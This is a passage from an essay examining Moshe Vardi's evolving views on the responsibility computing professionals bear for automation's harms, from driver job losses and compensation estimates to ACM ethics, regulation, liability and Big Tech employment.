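Ordinary safety equipment also changes who dies. Early airbags killed some children and small adults in crashes they would otherwise have survived, but few people concluded that carmakers should have left airbags out. Engineers redesigned them, and parents moved children to the back seat. If automation lowers the risk for every group of road users, each person has a reason to accept it beforehand, even though some people will die who would otherwise have lived. Lin's point then becomes a condition on deployment, that automation must lower the risk for every group. The German code comes close to this condition by making safety "for all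 road users" the primary purpose of automated transport.

Another reason to care about a single death is that a software fault is present in every car running the same version, while a drunk driver's mistake ends with the crash. Investigating one crash can therefore prevent many others, and a company that dismisses it as statistically insignificant will miss the fault.

### May some lose their living so that others live?

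Vardi writes that saving lives "must take precedence", but he introduces the sentence with "in the balance", which suggests that he is weighing the number of lives saved against the number of jobs lost. If so, his argument depends on getting those numbers right. If he means instead that any number of lives outweighs any number of jobs, few people live by his rule. Societies accept some deaths for the sake of commerce every time they set a speed limit above walking pace.

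For the United States, a rough estimate supports Vardi's argument if automation is complete, because it would prevent more deaths than the job losses would cause. Lin puts road deaths at the time at more than 32,000 a year, and preventing 90% of them would save about 29,000 people annually. About 3.8 million Americans drove for a living, and losing work can shorten lives. In Case and Deaton's data, about 0.4% of middle-aged white Americans died each year. If the drivers' death rate was roughly the same, then even in the extreme case where all of them lost their jobs and that rate doubled permanently, there would be about 16,000 extra deaths a year, well below the number saved.

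This result could change if automation replaces paid drivers first. Companies have the most to gain from automation because they pay their drivers' wages, while private motorists, who drive most of the miles, may keep driving for decades. If every paid driver lost their job when automated vehicles covered only 20% of the miles, the lives saved would fall to under 6,000 a year. A lasting rise of a little over a third in the drivers' death rate would then cancel the benefit. That is still a pessimistic assumption, and most displaced drivers would presumably find other work. But Vardi compares the full benefit with the full loss of jobs as though both would happen at the same time.

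Compensation would make the exchange fairer, and the country could afford it. Paying all 3.8 million drivers $50,000 a year for two years would be a one-time cost of $380 billion. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it assesses safety rules, so preventing 29,000 deaths would be worth about the same amount every year. That value isn't cash, however, so taxpayers would have to fund the payments. Economists sometimes call a change an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they don't, but that possibility doesn't help a driver who has lost his income unless he is actually paid.

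Money also doesn't replace an occupation, and Vardi's worry about suicide and substance abuse concerns more than lost pay. Even so, drivers cannot reasonably ask to preserve demand for their work if that means other people keep dying. When a government closes an asbestos mine, the miners are owed help, but they can't insist that the mine stay open. Seen this way, compensation is part of deploying automated driving justly, though Vardi treats it as a separate matter.

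### What do computing professionals owe the drivers?

The duty to address consequences requires a reason why people who build a technology should answer for its social effects. The rules that Borenstein and colleagues discuss provide one by making designers and developers share responsibility for effects they can foresee. Vardi foresees the job losses, and members of the ACM could foresee them too after reading his editorial.

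A sceptic might say that engineers should make the cars work and leave unemployment to economists and legislators. The philosopher Richard De George took a similar view of the Ford Pinto. He argued that engineers should not generally have to challenge their managers' decisions, partly because doing so could end their careers, and that regulators were mainly responsible for correcting the danger. Borenstein and colleagues reject this view because standards and regulations often lag behind technology. Their reasoning also applies to jobs, since the people building an automated truck know whether it will work years before a labour ministry does, and they can say so without being experts on employment.

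The duty is easy to defend partly because it requires so little. A programmer could meet it by admitting that drivers will suffer and attending a seminar with a sociologist. A more useful version would have companies give governments and unions honest deployment timetables and fund some of the research on what happens to the drivers. The ACM might find even that difficult to ask for. Borenstein and colleagues suspect that professional societies hesitate to promote good conduct beyond their codes because their members can't agree on what to endorse, and Toxen and Gurevich objected to much less.

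## How did Vardi's view of responsibility develop afterwards?

### A summit on AI and work

By October 2016, Vardi planned to act on his own advice to work with social scientists by holding a one-day summit in Washington on AI and the future of work. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had recommended a $69,000 grant for it. Under the proposal, which Kumar (2016) describes in *AI Researcher Moshe Vardi*, technologists would meet economists, sociologists and humanists in a city where policymakers and the heads of funding agencies could easily attend. Vardi first proposed spring 2017 and later set the date for 12 December.

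The programme covered training, the effect on communities, the loss of mid-skill jobs, freelance work, shared prosperity and the market power of large companies. The topic of communities included driving jobs, for which Vardi's editorial had given only a national figure. Kumar reports that drivers hold up to 9% of jobs in the Bronx and Queens and up to 7% in parts of southern California and Texas, while the national share, calculated from the Commerce Department's count, is less than 3%. Losing these jobs might therefore do great damage in a few places even if the national economy could absorb the loss.

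Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project had paid for the institute's grants. Musk's company Tesla was already selling partial automation, so he stood to profit from automated driving while helping to fund a discussion of the jobs it would end. Attendance was voluntary, and the plan placed no demands on the companies that were automating the work.

### Law instead of ethics

In a column early in 2018, Vardi asked everyone in computing, "We have created this technology; What is our social responsibility?" He included academics, because companies build on universities' research and hire their students. His model was Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group from the early 1980s that had argued that nobody could write software reliable enough for a proposed American missile shield. It dissolved in 2013, and Vardi wanted the ACM to lead such work instead. He later reused the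 column in an essay, *How To Be An Ethical Technologist* (2023).

That same year, the public learned that the firm Cambridge Analytica had taken personal data from millions of Facebook profiles without consent and used it for political purposes. Newspapers wrote of an ethics crisis in computing, and universities hurried to add ethics courses. In his January 2019 column, *Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?*, Vardi doubted both that there was an ethics crisis and that ethics courses were the remedy.

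Vardi begins his 2019 column with cars. The Ford Model T went into production in 1908, and the fatality rate from crashes has been falling for over a century. He credits safer cars, safer roads, driving licences and drunk-driving laws, not ethics training for drivers. He doesn't mention automation in the column, although in the 2016 editorial he had used road deaths as a reason to automate driving and had not discussed road policy.

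Vardi then turns to "surveillance capitalism", the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff's name for collecting personal data to sell targeted advertising. This business is enormously profitable and, in many countries, legal. He thinks it is unreasonable to expect a company to give it up because of ethical qualms, and he calls it "misguided" to criticize these companies as unethical. If society finds the business offensive, it should pass laws against it. He accepts that such laws have an ethical basis. For example, people ban the trade in human organs because they find it repugnant, but they enforce the ban through law.

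Vardi responds to the industry's usual objection, that regulation stifles innovation, by arguing that regulation is supposed to stifle the kinds of innovation the public doesn't want. He adds that it can encourage other kinds, as car regulation did for safety and fuel efficiency. He admits that regulation is imprecise and can do unpredictable damage when used carelessly.

In 2019 Vardi gave the main responsibility to the state, with the law to enforce it, whereas in 2016 he had named nobody to enforce the duty to address consequences. The later view fits the case of the displaced drivers better. A haulage company that can legally and profitably replace its drivers will probably do so, whatever its engineers learned about ethics at university, and only a government can tax the savings or guarantee the drivers an income.

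Vardi's argument overlooks how moral outrage can help bring about regulation. He says the industry had lobbied successfully against regulation for decades. To overcome that lobbying, people have to want the laws badly enough, and moral outrage is one of the things that makes them want laws. For example, Congress passed the main American car safety law in 1966, after Ralph Nader had turned the carmakers' conduct into a scandal. The comparison with drivers is also a little unfair to the new courses, which were for the people who design the product. Those people have far more influence over its safety than any one driver has over the accident rate.

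### What he asked of the ACM

In March 2020 Vardi wanted the ACM to add "for the public good" to its statement of purpose. The full statement would then read "to advance the science and profession of computing for the public good", according to the Communications of the ACM summary of the column *Advancing Computing as a Science and Profession–But to What End?*

The ACM Code of Ethics already contained the same idea. ACM updated the code in 2018 because computing had advanced and spread into every part of society. The update replaced the 1992 version, which Østvold had cited in the debate about weapons. According to the new version's opening lines, computing professionals should reflect on the wider impacts of their work, "consistently supporting the public good". ACM describes this as an obligation "both individually and collectively". It also treats violations of the code as inconsistent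 with membership and advises members to consider reporting them. The code is close to the editorial's second duty but broader, because it covers the work itself as well as what professionals do about its effects.

Vardi's *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior*, from March 2022, applied the code to the ACM's own dealings. In it he called surveillance capitalism unethical, a criticism he had called misguided three years earlier. The ACM had begun to require anyone who nominated or endorsed a candidate for an ACM award to attest that, to the best of their knowledge, the candidate had not violated the code. Yet Google was funding the $1 million prize for the Turing Award, the ACM's highest honour. Vardi asked how the attestation should apply to officers and technical leaders of companies like Google, and whether the profession should hold them accountable for their companies' decisions. He didn't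 answer either question, but called for "difficult and nuanced conversations".

Vardi did find one part of the ACM that had acted. In December 2020 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru left Google's ethical AI team in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers had asked her either to withdraw the paper or to remove the names of all the Google authors. Google then fired Margaret Mitchell, another leading member of the team, and the ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency suspended Google's sponsorship. A professional society can impose sanctions such as refusing money or withholding prizes without waiting for a legislature. These sanctions probably do little harm to a company of Google's size, except to its reputation among the researchers it wants to hire.

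### Making companies pay

In November 2022 Vardi wrote about a stronger sanction, legal liability. According to the Computing Research Association's *Senior Editor of Communications of the ACM, Moshe Vardi, Shares Concern* (2022), his column blamed the slow progress of computer security on a "market failure" in which companies put speed and efficiency first because they seldom pay for the harm when attackers get in. Customers click through an online licence, which the companies claim releases them from any duty to protect those customers. Vardi drew on Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of technology and ethics, who objects that customers have no real power to negotiate these terms and that the computing industry escapes the strict liability other vendors face.

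Under strict liability, a seller pays for the harm a defective product causes even if nobody can prove carelessness. The rule suits software because hundreds of people may have worked on a program, so an injured customer has little chance of finding out whose mistake caused the harm. It makes the company responsible, and because courts enforce it, companies would find it harder to ignore than any of Vardi's other proposals.

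Such a rule would help a pedestrian injured by a faulty driverless car, but not a truck driver who loses his job because the automated truck works well, since courts don't treat successful competition as a defect. The public policy Vardi called for in 2019 is still better suited than liability to addressing job loss, the harm that worried him most in 2016.

### Everyone in computing

Vardi turned to the computing profession as a whole in *Who Is Responsible Around Here?* (2023), a column about ChatGPT and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. According to the column's summary in Communications of the ACM, readers should stop talking about "Responsible AI," and all computing professionals should accept responsibility, starting with the ACM.

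The same issue carried an interview in which Vardi cited the Amish as an example. Their elders consider how a new technology will affect the community before they allow it, so they accept mobile phones, which let people talk to each other, but not cars, which take people away from the community. Vardi wasn't sure that computing could do the same. He also told Communications of the ACM that after one of his early talks on automation and labour, somebody had warned him not to give such talks because they would be "bad for funding". The editorial's second duty begins with acknowledging harm, and even that can put a researcher's funding at risk when it comes from the industry.

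Vardi had also helped design a course on the ethics of technology at Rice, despite his doubts in 2019. Students write an essay on their own response to the question of social responsibility instead of taking a final exam. He finds some of the essays very moving, which is a reason to keep teaching the course, though it doesn't show that graduates behave differently at work.

In *How To Be An Ethical Technologist*, Vardi turns to individuals because, he argues, it makes no sense to expect ethical conduct from corporations, which are driven by profit, or from machines, which are built by people. He had used the same premise about profit in 2019 to argue for regulation. It supports both conclusions, because companies that won't restrain themselves need restraint from outside, from inside, or both.

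Vardi's *Computing, You Have Blood on Your Hands!*, from January 2024, is much angrier than the 2016 editorial. He cites Amnesty International's accusation that Facebook's parent company, Meta, "substantially contributed" to human rights violations against the Rohingya in Myanmar through algorithms that amplified hatred of them. He also reports that suicide among American children aged 10 to 14 nearly tripled between 2007 and 2017. He notes that the iPhone came out in 2007 and Facebook's app for it in 2008, and asks, "Coincidence?" The dates prove little, as with the lost jobs and rising mortality in the earlier editorial. The Facebook documents that Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 are better evidence, because the company's own staff wrote in them that it made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls.

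Vardi concludes from this that "all computing professionals" must accept responsibility for the state of computing. But the documents implicate particular people at one company, and someone who writes hospital software did not harm the Rohingya. Spreading the responsibility across the whole profession makes Meta's share look smaller than it is. Vardi calls admitting the problem a "necessary first step" but does not say what should follow.

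He discussed remedies further in Vardi and Steffen's *Let's Talk AI with Moshe Y. Vardi*, an interview from about a year after ChatGPT's release. He wanted the industry to slow down and discuss benefits and risks before releasing a product, and he wanted "forward-looking laws" instead of arguments afterwards about who is liable. If governments create an agency to regulate AI, he said, it should employ lawyers and philosophers as well as AI experts, because technologists don't understand enough about society. Such an agency would give legal powers to the kind of collaboration with social scientists that the editorial recommended.

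Vardi's advice to "slow down" is awkward given his 2016 editorial, because on his figures any delay to automated driving means more deaths. He hasn't withdrawn that argument. In the 2023 essay he still calls the life-saving potential of driverless cars "enormous", repeating a passage from the 2018 column, and he expects further harm to working-class people "as driving gets automated", but he gives no new date for when that will happen. In the interview with Steffen he sounds warier of forecasts in general, admitting that he had not foreseen ChatGPT and had expected a COVID vaccine to take five years when it took one.

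Vardi could reconcile the two positions. His main complaint in the interview is about smartphones, which companies sold to children before anyone had asked how the phones would affect them. He has high praise for the quick development of the vaccine. Driverless cars have a similar purpose to the vaccine, so he could want them soon and still want other products to wait. But every company would say its own product belongs with the vaccine, so somebody independent would have to judge.

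### Is it ethical to work for Big Tech?

In January 2025, Vardi published *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, which keeps his 2019 call for laws but withdraws his claim that computing has no ethics crisis. He also asks whether it is ethical to work for the big technology companies, a question he had previously avoided. His answer is "It depends", though he thinks most people would agree that working for a tobacco company is unethical.

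Vardi's example is Uber under its founder Travis Kalanick, when, according to Wired, the company skirted regulations, shrugged off safety issues and had a workplace "rife with sexual harassment". Many employees knew about this and stayed. A whistleblower gave the Guardian more than 124,000 company files, but only in 2022, years after Kalanick stepped down as chief executive. Vardi concludes that most workers in these companies are not asking themselves hard questions, which he considers the ethics crisis. He offers no survey to support this conclusion, and in 2022 he himself reported that many Google employees condemned the treatment of Gebru's paper as censorship.

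Here Vardi returns to placing responsibility on the individual, as he did in 2016, with only conscience to enforce it. The demand is much heavier this time, because people could acknowledge harm and talk to social scientists, as he asked in 2016, without losing their jobs.

One reader replied under the column that it was unfair and inaccurate to blame workers for their companies' conduct. The reader wrote that workers are caught between their employer's expectations and their own values, and that the same pressures exist in other industries, so Vardi should look at the system that produces them. This is the strongest objection to his later view. Vardi himself had made a good argument for it in the interview with Steffen, where he complained that industries escape regulation by presenting social problems as personal choices, as when they urge people to recycle plastic that nobody can avoid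 buying.

Vardi's writing contains an answer to this objection. He never offers individual conscience as a replacement for regulation, and in the 2025 column he says he was right to advocate laws. An engineer also has more power over a product than a shopper has over plastic, because she can refuse a task, warn the public or leave. But the objection still limits what he can ask of individual engineers, because a company can easily replace one who leaves and has much more to fear from a hundred who object together.

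Another reader, who had spent 17 years at Google before moving to Meta, defended staying. In this reader's experience, people at these companies hold many different views, and some jobs there involve keeping users safe or making sure the company obeys the law. Those jobs are worth doing, but the legal ones exist only because there are laws to obey, which supports what Vardi wrote in 2019. Gebru and Mitchell also had jobs meant to improve Google from the inside. The reader added that advertising had paid for newspapers and broadcasting too, and that attacks on it could push good information behind paywalls. Vardi doesn't really answer this in his columns, because he doesn't say who would pay for free services if the law ended targeted advertising.

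### When programmers' own jobs are at risk

Leaving a job on principle has become harder to afford since then. In 2023 Vardi said that his undergraduates could probably earn more in Silicon Valley than an assistant professor. *Computing Is Indeed a Discipline in Crisis* (Vardi, 2025) described worsening job prospects for computing graduates, shrinking federal research funds and the dominance of industry interests. In his July 2026 *Communications of the ACM* column, *Whither Computing?*, Vardi wrote that "now we have disrupted ourselves" and reported that companies were laying off developers by the tens of thousands while coding agents took over beginners' work.

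Vardi asked the ACM's incoming leaders for a deep conversation about the future of the field, modelled on a task force that had studied the offshoring of programming jobs in 2005 and 2006. In the same issue, the editor-in-chief, James Larus, doubted that the ACM was still a professional society. Membership fees brought in $1.4 million of its $25.2 million revenue in 2024, while its digital library brought in $19.3 million. Larus wrote that the ACM rarely takes positions on important topics and that he had not seen its name in the debates about AI. The ACM can do little to enforce its code of ethics, because programmers, unlike doctors, need no licence to practise and could keep working if it expelled them.
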